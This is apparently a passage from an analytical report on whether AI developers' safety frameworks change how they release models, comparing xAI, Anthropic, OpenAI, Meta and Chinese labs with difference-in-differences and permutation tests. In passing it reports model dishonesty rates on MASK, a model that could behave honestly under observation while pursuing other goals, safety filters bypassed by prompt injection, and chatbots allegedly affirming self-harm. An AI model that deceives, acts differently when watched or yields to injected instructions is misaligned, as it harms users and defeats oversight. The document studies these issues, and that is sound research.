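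OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default", but also gave its own reasons for releasing Sol in stages. It judged Sol to be below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but paired it with stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model. OpenAI had used access tiers before. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme already gave verified defenders more help from GPT-5.5, and in the spring it offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders of critical infrastructure, as Neowin reported.

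It isn't publicly known whether the government reviewed Grok 4.5. xAI doesn't mention a review in the model card, and Axios' launch report mentions the government's request only in connection with GPT-5.6. Since the executive order relies on voluntary cooperation, xAI could have shared the model without announcing it. Officials may also have seen less reason to step in, because xAI didn't claim that Grok 4.5 beat its rivals' largest models.

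| Restriction | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for vetted partners only | Anthropic, working with the government | Risk of cyberattacks |
| Fable 5 passes cyber and biology requests to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Risk of misuse |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended on 12 June | Government order for foreign nationals, which Anthropic applied to everyone | National security |
| Sol for about 20 partners until 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government assessment, plus OpenAI's own caution |
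| Grok 4.5 not in the EU or in consumer apps at launch | xAI | None given |

A simple formula shows how much information the government's involvement removes. Let D be the highest level on the access scale that a developer would choose by itself, and G the highest that the government would accept. The level that outsiders observe is

$$Y = \min(D, G)$$

During its 13-day preview, Sol was at Y = 1, and the government would accept no more than that, so G = 1. OpenAI's own choice could have been D = 1, which would fit its remarks about a phased release, or D = 2, which would fit its complaint about the process. The public record would be the same either way, so analysts should exclude those days when they measure OpenAI's caution, or calculate the result once with each value of D.

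### Why these releases don't isolate frameworks

All four models came from companies with safety frameworks (F = 1), so differences among these releases can't be an effect of having a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are known for their frameworks, restricted their strongest models, while xAI, which also had a framework, didn't. An analyst who sorted companies by reputation could mistake this difference for an effect of having a framework.

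The version of xAI's framework that applied to Grok 4.5 took effect eight days before the model launched. In it, xAI (2026) lists tiered access among the measures it "may" take, such as keeping a model's full functionality for trusted partners and government agencies. No particular hacking score triggers a restricted release, so xAI could have complied fully with the framework and still offered Grok 4.5 to everyone.

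Comparing Anthropic's own models gives better evidence about what evaluations change. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 twelve days apart, so its culture and framework were much the same for both. Yet it let everyone use the weaker model's hacking ability and let only vetted partners use the stronger model's. We would expect this difference if Anthropic's assessment of a model's capabilities affected the terms of release.

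A shortage of computing power explains this difference poorly, though it may have kept Mythos Preview from the public in the spring. A company that is short of capacity has a reason to limit how much people use a model, and Anthropic did limit Fable's place in subscription plans. It has much less reason to restrict questions about hacking and biology in particular. Anthropic also charged the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restrictions on particular topics are therefore better evidence that evaluations have an effect than a decision to withhold a whole model is.

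The evidence that frameworks have an effect is weaker. Anthropic had said in April that its framework didn't require it to restrict Mythos Preview, so it may have restricted Mythos 5 for reasons outside the framework as well.

An analyst has to compare adopters with non-adopters to learn anything about frameworks from levels of access. In the same summer, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with a plan to publish its weights, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Both companies chose level 3, which makes the gap between the groups look large, but both had also published the weights of earlier, weaker models. They seem to favour open release as a general strategy rather than decide on it after testing each model. An adopter can also publish a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025.

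### Releases after July 2026

Anthropic kept its two tiers when it restored access in July, after the events of June. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, and its November announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describe the same split. xAI, by contrast, widened access to Grok 4.5. On 28 July, GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, a coding assistant, on plans ranging from individual subscriptions to those for large companies.

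Complaints about missing safety documents also continued, against OpenAI as well as xAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking the same California law with its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it hadn't done so. OpenAI restricts access more than xAI does, so strict access terms don't guarantee complete documentation, and an analyst should record the two separately.

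A Grok model that clearly beats Mythos 5 at hacking would be the most informative future release. xAI could defend its terms for Grok 4.5 by pointing out that Opus 4.8, which has almost the same score, was already public. It could not make that argument for a stronger model. If xAI again offered no vetted tier, a difference in capability could no longer explain why its terms are looser than Anthropic's.

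## Following one developer before and after it adopts a framework

A developer's own earlier releases are often a better comparison than another company's, because a developer's owner, culture and market usually change less in a few months than they vary between companies. Comparing a developer with itself therefore removes much of the selection bias. xAI suits this approach because it made one major release six weeks before adopting its final policy in August 2025 and several soon afterwards.

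A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of a framework from changes across the industry. If every developer began publishing model cards sooner in late 2025, xAI might have done so even without a policy. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change over the same period at another developer that didn't adopt or drop a framework.

Let A₀ and A₁ be the average outcome at the adopting developer before and after adoption, and C₀ and C₁ the averages at the comparison developer in the same two periods. The estimate is

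$$(A_1 - A_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

If one company is always 20 days slower than the other, those 20 days are in both A₀ and A₁ and cancel out. Changes over time cancel only if both companies share them. To see this, write A₁* for what the adopter would have averaged in the later period without a framework. Adding and subtracting it turns the estimate into

$$(A_1 - A_1^*) + \big[(A_1^* - A_0) - (C_1 - C_0)\big]$$

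The first term is the effect of the framework. The bracket is zero only if both developers would have changed by the same amount without the framework, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe A₁*, so analysts usually check whether the two developers moved together over several earlier periods. They can't do this for xAI's model cards, because xAI had published none before August 2025.

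### xAI before its final policy

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February 2025. It covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. Grok 3 came out a week later without a model card. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final policy arrived on 20 August, 102 days late.

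Grok 4 came out in between. Musk unveiled it late on 9 July and users could try it immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. It had no model card either. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calling this "reckless". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also criticised xAI publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, but gave no results. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

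xAI answered some of this in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which bears the same date as the final policy. The card reports tests of biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, which fits Hendrycks's account. But xAI gives no dates for the tests, so the card can't show that the company had these results on 9 July, let alone that they affected the launch.

The clearest sign that adoption mattered is a change in Grok 4's safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, says that the model had no meaningful guardrails in July. It still gave instructions for making a nerve agent shortly after xAI published the model card, but refused about a week later. xAI says it added biology filters because Grok 4 scored highly on biology tests. If so, the test results led xAI to restrict the model, but only after the public had been using it for weeks.

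The results may also have influenced the policy. The February draft contained example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and Grok 4 exceeded all of them:

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 15% | 60% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% |
| Repairing lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 76% |
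| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |

The final policy drops all six limits. The draft supports a more charitable explanation than the apparent one, which is that xAI removed rules its new model would break. xAI presented the figures as placeholders and reported that the much older GPT-4 had already scored 82% on the hazardous biology test. A 65% limit on raw ability would have ruled out almost any new model, so xAI may have meant the limits to apply with safeguards switched on.

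### A model that failed its test

xAI (2025) kept two numerical criteria for deployment in the August policy. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the benchmark MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally and counts the first answer as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model states. Evasions don't count as lies, so a model that lies 49% of the time isn't necessarily honest the other 51%. AI Lab Watch argues that the test has little to do with catastrophic risk, because a model could behave honestly while testers watch and pursue other goals later. That is a good objection, but the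 criterion is still useful here because it is public and numerical.

xAI released its next model, Grok Code Fast 1, on 28 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025). xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated two days earlier and gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, measured on the final version. xAI therefore seems to have known before the launch that the model had failed.

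Outsiders can rarely see what a developer does after a bad result, but in this case they can. xAI launched the model anyway, explaining that the score raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability it had measured.

The Information reported that xAI had broken its policy, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accusing the company of doing so quietly. The criterion has no exception for coding models. But under another part of xAI's policy, the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risk found by one benchmark. xAI could have invoked this clause but didn't. Whether or not the launch was a breach, the failed test didn't prevent it, and nothing in the card suggests that xAI changed the terms of release because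 of the score.

The next two models came close to the limit or crossed it. Grok 4 Fast, from September, can answer with or without a reasoning step. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, and the second rate is over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, lists rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without.

A score of 49% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Grok 4.1's true rate may not have been under the limit. xAI says it trained the model to be more honest, and it may have kept training it until the score was low enough to pass, which would be a real effect of the policy. But xAI had just released two models that each had a mode that scored above the limit, so a pass by one point could equally be luck.

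It is also unclear whether Grok 4.1 met the other criterion. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the tester added a prompt injection (text designed to get past the filter). The policy doesn't specify whether the 5% limit applies under attack. The model might also have refused some of the questions that the filter missed.

### How late the model cards were

The delay between a model's release and the publication of its model card is easier to compare across developers than a dishonesty rate. xAI's record follows.

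| Model | Public release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | No card | Undefined |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |

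Developers date their own model cards, and the dates can be wrong. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI edited the Grok 4 card on 21 or 22 August, removing the UK AI Security Institute's name as an outside tester, but left 20 August as the date of the last update. An archived copy of the web page is better evidence of when a card changed.

Release dates can be ambiguous too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared seven weeks after the model's public beta, but a week before 14 April, the release date that Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives for its own service. The beta is the better starting point for questions about risk, because the public could already use the model then.

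xAI's delay between launching a model and publishing its model card fell by 42 days from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. Anthropic published its system cards on launch day throughout 2025, so its delay did not change, and the difference-in-differences estimate is a 42-day reduction.

Comparing xAI with Google gives a different result. Google had had a framework since May 2024, but it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after launching the model on 25 March. It released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 with a card on the same day. Google's delay therefore fell by 22 days even though it had a framework throughout. Subtracting those 22 days from xAI's improvement leaves only 20 days.

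The choice of later release matters even more. A minus sign in this table means a shorter delay, and the last column assumes that Google's delay stayed at zero in 2026:

| Later xAI release | Change since Grok 4 | Estimate using Anthropic | Estimate using Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | −42 days | −42 days | −20 days |
| Grok 4.5 | −36 days | −36 days | −14 days |
| Grok 4.20 | +7 days | +7 days | +29 days |

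Google is a better comparison for xAI than Anthropic is, because Google had room to publish its reports sooner. Anthropic was already publishing on launch day, so it had no delay to reduce under pressure from critics or regulators. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both been criticized for late reports before Grok 4 came out, so the same pressure may explain part of the change at both Google and xAI.

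The 42-day figure is also partly an artefact. xAI published the Grok 4 card on the day it adopted the policy, so the delay measures the time from Grok 4's launch to the policy's adoption. If xAI had never adopted a policy, Grok 4 might never have had a card, just as Grok 3 never did. Asking only whether a card was available on launch day avoids this problem. On that measure, xAI went from no to yes. Google did too, so using it as the comparison gives an estimated effect of zero. Using Anthropic, which stayed at yes, or DeepSeek, which stayed at no, attributes the whole change at xAI to the framework.

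Each of these estimates rests on one release per company per period, so an analyst should report the full range rather than choose a comparison developer after seeing the results.

### Better documents, mixed behaviour

Prompt cards give the public more information, but they aren't evidence that xAI's models became safer or that its decisions changed. xAI ran some of its own tests on models from before and after it adopted its framework, which allows a rough check. In every row of the table, a lower number is safer.

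| xAI's test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest answers (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| Gives in to a user's wrong answer | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Hijacked by planted instructions | 2% | 5% | 33% |

Grok 4.1, whose model card came out promptly, did worse than Grok 4 on four of the five tests and no better on the fifth. Grok 4.20, whose card came out late, improved on three tests and got much worse on two. xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain Grok 4.20's gain in honesty, and it tested that model with a modified version of MASK, the honesty test. These results don't look like a steady effect of the policy.

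Some older scores can't be compared with newer ones. While testing Grok 4.1's refusals, xAI discovered that it had run the test for previous cards only in English, though it had described the test as multilingual. The near-perfect refusal rates in the Grok 4 card may therefore have been higher than a full test would have shown, and readers had no way to know this. Microsoft's *Grok 4* reports that the model was less aligned in Microsoft's own evaluations than others the company offered through the same service, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

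Outside testing may have improved. For Grok 4.20, xAI let unnamed third parties probe an early version for dangerous answers, deception and scheming. It had named no outside testers for Grok 4.1. But an early Grok 4 model card credited the UK AI Security Institute before xAI removed the name, so outside testing probably didn't begin with the policy.

### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta changed its releases more visibly than xAI did. In April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4, but in 2026 it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. Its leading model moved from level 3 to level 2 on the access scale. Meta also gave a fuller account of Muse Spark's risks than of Llama 4's.

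The adoption of a framework can't explain this change, because Meta had one before both launches. The April 2026 revision might have contributed, but several other things changed in the same year:

- Leadership. Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and brought in Alexandr Wang, a founder of Scale AI, to run it.
- Strategy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source, partly for safety reasons.
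- Capability. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, whereas Muse Spark was strong enough for Meta to give it a "high" risk rating before safeguards.

Zuckerberg made his statement well before Muse Spark came out. If Meta had already decided to keep its best models closed, the biology results may only have confirmed the choice. A commercial motive would also be enough to explain the decision. Alibaba has no framework and still keeps its strongest Qwen models closed, while OpenAI, which has one, published the weights of gpt-oss. Companies have moved in both directions, so there is no obvious common trend to subtract from Meta's change.

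Meta's next releases could provide a better test. If Meta published the weights of models it rated "moderate" and withheld those it rated "high", while its leadership and strategy stayed the same, the ratings would be a more convincing explanation for its decisions.

### Weaker pause pledges as a test in reverse

If adopting a commitment changes a developer's releases, weakening it should reverse the change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own red lines, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

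The releases that followed don't show an obvious loosening. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, but two months later it made its most restrictive launch decision to date by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Meta loosened its rule for "high"-risk models in April, but it might have released Muse Spark under the old rule too. Google rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its danger thresholds, so a pause pledge wouldn't have applied to it.

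If a developer drops its pledge to pause and its releases continue as before, that is weak evidence that the pledge never mattered. A pledge to pause affects only a model that would trigger it, and such models may be rare. Suppose the old pledge would have stopped one release in twenty. The chance that it would have stopped none of the next five is 0.95⁵, about 77%, so an observer would usually see no change even if the pledge had been binding.

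The timing of a change can also mislead, because a company has most reason to weaken a pledge when it expects its next model to break it. A looser release afterwards could then reflect the stronger model, the weaker pledge or both. xAI dropped its 50% limit on MASK in June 2026, but its published scores give no sign that it expected a model to exceed the limit. The last score it had published under that limit, for Grok 4.20 in April, was 27%.

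### How the 2026 laws disturb the comparison

California's Senate Bill 53 makes before-and-after comparisons much harder from January 2026, because it starts requiring both a framework (the treatment) and a report with each new model (one of the outcomes) at the same time. If a large American company adopts its first framework in 2026 and starts publishing reports promptly, the law could explain both changes.

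Subtracting the change at another company doesn't solve this, even if the law covers both. The law requires companies to publish reports by launch day, and according to The National Law Review, this also applies to substantially modified models. Only a company that had been publishing late has to change its habits to comply, and difference-in-differences would count that change as an effect of the company's framework.

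The law didn't immediately make xAI publish its model cards on time. The cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 both came out after the public could use the models, though whether a beta counts as deployment under the law is a legal question. The next card came out faster and was online by the day after SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), which is dated 12 August. xAI had adopted no new framework since Grok 4.5, so the complaint about that model's late card is a more likely cause of the improvement.

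European rules may also affect the timing. Grok 4.5 wasn't available in the EU at launch, and xAI expected to offer it there in mid-July, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, says model most capable for coding, office work*. The Grok 4.5 card is dated 14 July. A year earlier, xAI published the Grok 4 card less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply, and described its results as covering versions available in the EU. These coincidences are weak evidence, but xAI may have written both the August 2025 policy and the Grok 4 card with European regulators in mind.

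The owner also changed. By the time of Grok 4.5, the company had gone public and bought Cursor, as Axios reported. The cleanest comparison stops at the end of 2025, with Grok 4 before the framework and Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 after it.

The California law also gives companies a new reason to change what their frameworks contain. It requires large developers to follow their own policies, so a launch like Grok Code Fast 1's could now expose a company to a fine. A company can reduce that risk by obeying a numerical limit or by removing it. xAI removed its MASK limit within six months of the law taking effect and hasn't explained why. If other companies respond to the law by removing limits, later frameworks will contain fewer criteria that a model can visibly fail, and outsiders will have fewer chances to see what a developer does when its model fails one.

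## Adjusting for scale, market position and culture

Few developers have made enough releases both before and after adopting a safety framework to serve as their own comparison, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different companies. Those companies also differ in how capable their models are, how they earn money, which customers and courts they face, which countries they operate in and how their founders think about risk. Any of these differences could produce a gap between companies with and without frameworks, even if the frameworks had no effect.

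### Capability and scale

All developers take more care with stronger models, because staff find more to worry about and governments ask for early access. Suppose developers hold every strong model for 40 days before release and every weaker one for 10, whether or not they have a safety framework. If 80% of adopters' releases are strong models but only 20% of non-adopters' are, adopters wait 34 days on average and non-adopters wait 16. Frameworks cause none of that 18-day gap, which disappears when an analyst compares models of similar strength.

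The groups do differ in capability. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months, which put it roughly level with GPT-5. The method treats models like students sitting an exam. The chance that model i solves task j is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted ability into a rating like those used in chess, on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time would be one that GPT-5.5 solved about 93% of the time.

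A model below a safety framework's capability threshold doesn't trigger that threshold's safeguards. OpenAI's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, so GPT-5 had not reached that level. If DeepSeek V4 is no better than GPT-5, it probably wouldn't reach "High" either, and it might have been released without extra protection against hacking even under OpenAI's framework.

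A model being below a capability threshold can explain missing delays and safeguards but not missing tests, because the developer has to test the model to learn that it is below the threshold. Google rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold for biology and reported the tests, while DeepSeek mentioned none for V4.

The eight-month figure also averages over very different fields:

| CAISI's test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
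|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Converting software to another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

DeepSeek V4 was well behind Opus 4.6 at hacking but level with it in science. It could plausibly have triggered a biology gate, although knowing science isn't the same as being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their biology safeguards in 2025, when their best models were about as capable overall as DeepSeek V4.

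The size of the lag also depends on who measures it. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public.

More recent estimates of the gap are smaller. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla for Chinese models in general. In July, however, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

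If thresholds stay where they are, a lag only delays the point at which a gate would apply. On UK AISI's narrower hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. If Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were roughly equal at hacking, GLM-5.2 had reached the level at which OpenAI's cybersecurity gate began to apply. DeepSeek V4 was therefore plausibly too weak to need a gate, but it is doubtful that GLM-5.2 was.

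Scale is a related confounder, because expert red-teaming costs about the same however many customers a developer has. CAISI (2026) gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million. A $5 million testing programme would take almost 5% of that, but a negligible share of Google's revenue. A company in Z.ai's position might skip both the framework and the tests to save money.

Scale can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, reported no dangerous capability evaluations for Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai's stock market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so the company could probably have raised money for a safety team by then.

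### Selling access or giving away weights

Whether or not it has a safety framework, a developer that publishes its model weights can't enforce filters or limit access to vetted users, and it has a commercial reason to release quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen. A company that relies on this loop loses users to a rival during every week of extra testing.

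Most adopters sell access and most non-adopters publish weights, so the cases that break the pattern are the most useful:

| | Sells access only | Publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Muse Spark | gpt-oss, Llama 4 |
| **No framework** | Qwen 3.5 Max | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Mistral Large 3 |

Before publishing gpt-oss's weights, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful use to see how dangerous it could become. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.5 Max closed and mentioned no comparable tests. In these two cases, testing was associated with having a safety framework rather than with keeping the model closed.

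The pattern for jailbreak resistance looks different. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max tied with GPT-5.5 for the best HarmBench score, well ahead of the open models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies that sell access may protect their models against jailbreaks for commercial reasons, regardless of their published policies. But each of the unusual cells contains only one or two companies, so a single odd release could change either pattern.

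### Customers and lawsuits

A bank may want to see a model's test results before it buys access. A developer with many such customers has reason both to run tests and to publish a framework, so the tests may not be a result of the framework.

Lawsuits can have the same effect. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, in a suit modelled on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. A company that expects to defend itself in court benefits from a written safety policy and a file of test results.

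Companies in other industries have had this motive too. King and Lenox argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that joining a voluntary safety programme gives a chemical company a form of insurance, because after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. Companies that are more likely to have an accident or face a lawsuit gain the most from this protection, so legal exposure could lead riskier AI developers to adopt frameworks.

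The risk of lawsuits could also discourage testing, because a bad result on file shows that the company knew about a danger. We therefore can't tell in advance whether this risk makes the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters too large or too small.

### Country

All five adopters in the Future of Life Institute's index belong to American companies, and none of the four non-adopters does. Statistical adjustment therefore cannot separate the effect of having a framework from the effect of being American, and any gap between the groups could come from American courts, investors or customers.

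Including companies outside the index would partly address this problem. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates all have frameworks. Comparing their releases with Mistral's would at least show whether adopters still stand out when none of the companies is American or Chinese. But their models are mostly weaker than those in the index, so differences in capability would again complicate the comparison.

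When xAI launched Grok 3, it had no safety framework and published no model card, so being an American company evidently wasn't enough to make it publish one.

Strict local rules don't guarantee good practice either. Mistral operates under European law, which is among the most demanding on AI, but had the lowest overall score of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company.

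### Founders' attitude to risk

A founder who worries about catastrophe may publish a framework, hire a safety team and delay risky launches, all for the same reason, so the delays might have been just as long without the framework. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated may do none of these things. The Institute's reviewers say Mistral's leaders consistently play down severe risks and sometimes dismiss them.

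Culture is the hardest confounder to measure. Founders' public statements may be an unreliable measure, because the Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. xAI is hard to fit into any theory based on culture, because it has a safety framework but the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

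A framework can also change a company's culture. If xAI hired testers to carry out its policy and they later persuaded managers to delay a model, the policy would have caused that delay. Adjusting for the size of the safety team when the model launched would remove part of the policy's effect from the estimate, so any measure of culture should date from before the company adopted its framework. The same applies to other traits a framework could change, such as whether a company sells access.

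### What the index grades show

The July 2026 index can help show how much these differences could matter. Its seven reviewers gave each company letter grades, which convert to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A plus. Three of the six areas are useful here. Risk Assessment covers dangerous capability evaluations and outside testing. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use, among other things. Governance and Accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protections.

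| Company | Framework? | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| xAI | Yes | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
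| **Average, five adopters** | | **1.78** | **1.48** | **1.60** |
| **Average, Meta and xAI only** | | **1.00** | **0.35** | **0.65** |
| **Average, four non-adopters** | | **0** | **1.03** | **0.18** |

In Risk Assessment, every adopter scores higher than every non-adopter. In Current Harms, adopters lead by less than half a grade point, and that lead depends entirely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the remaining adopters, Meta and xAI, score 0.35, below the non-adopters' 1.03.

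Chinese regulation may explain some of the reversal. It focuses on prohibited content, which fits Z.ai's and Alibaba's decent grades in Current Harms and failing grades in Risk Assessment. But DeepSeek is under the same national rules and got only a D minus for Current Harms.

#### A permutation test

With only nine companies, a gap could easily arise by chance. A permutation test measures how easily. Imagine writing each company's grade on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing five of them into a pile labelled "adopters". The number of different piles is

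$$\binom{9}{5} = \frac{9!}{5!\,4!} = 126$$

If the adopter label were unrelated to the grades, each of the 126 possible ways to assign it would be equally likely. The analyst calculates the gap between the two groups' average grades for each assignment and counts the assignments in which adopters lead by at least as much as they actually do.

In Risk Assessment, only the real grouping, out of 126 possible ones, produces a gap this large. Such a gap would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time, so the lead is hard to attribute to luck. In Current Harms, 31 groupings, or about 25%, at least match the observed gap, so that lead could easily be due to which companies happen to be in each group.

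The test can also be run without the three leaders, which leaves six companies and 15 possible pairs. In Risk Assessment, the real pair, Meta and xAI, still has the largest lead of the 15. In Current Harms, 14 of the 15 pairs do at least as well as Meta and xAI.

Converting letters to numbers loses some detail because an F can stand for any score up to about 0.7. xAI's overall score of 0.65, for example, counts as an F. This doesn't affect the Risk Assessment count, where even xAI got a D minus, but it could change the count for Current Harms.

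The test can't show why the grades correlate with the label, because nobody assigned frameworks to companies at random. Labelling the two groups "American" and "not American" would give the same result, 1 in 126, because the groups contain the same companies. The reviewers also knew which companies they were grading, and Risk Assessment relies heavily on what companies disclose, which already favours adopters.

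### Outcomes a framework does not cover

Safety frameworks have little to do with whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager. If developers with frameworks did better on problems like this, the frameworks couldn't be the reason, and a more careful culture or a bigger budget would be a likely cause. In the selection-bias formula, the effect term for such an outcome is zero, so the whole gap between developers with and without frameworks is bias.

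Adopters have a poor record on some of these problems. In early 2026, several months after xAI finalised its framework, people used its Grok model to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. One family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, while the suits against Google concern Character.AI's chatbots. Reviewers also counted against Meta a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

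These cases are evidence against the idea that adopters are simply the more careful companies. If general carefulness explained xAI's lead over Mistral in Risk Assessment, we would expect xAI to have taken some care with images of real people.

However, counting incidents is unfair to large companies, because a chatbot with a hundred times as many users will be involved in more tragedies even if it is equally safe for each user. American families can also sue in American courts, and English-language reporters are more likely to notice when they do. An analyst would need incidents per user, but companies don't publish comparable figures. Lawsuits are also allegations until a court decides them.

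The Current Harms grade is also an imperfect check because it includes resistance to jailbreaks. A framework's safeguards could improve that resistance, so part of the gap in the grade might be an effect of the framework.

Governance and Accountability is in some ways a better check, because it mostly covers things like a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Adopters average 1.60 and non-adopters 0.18, and only 5 of the 126 ways to split the nine companies into groups of these sizes give a gap as large. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. A framework may contribute a little, since some include ways for staff to report violations, but it can hardly explain a gap this wide. Culture, size or American corporate law probably explains much of it.

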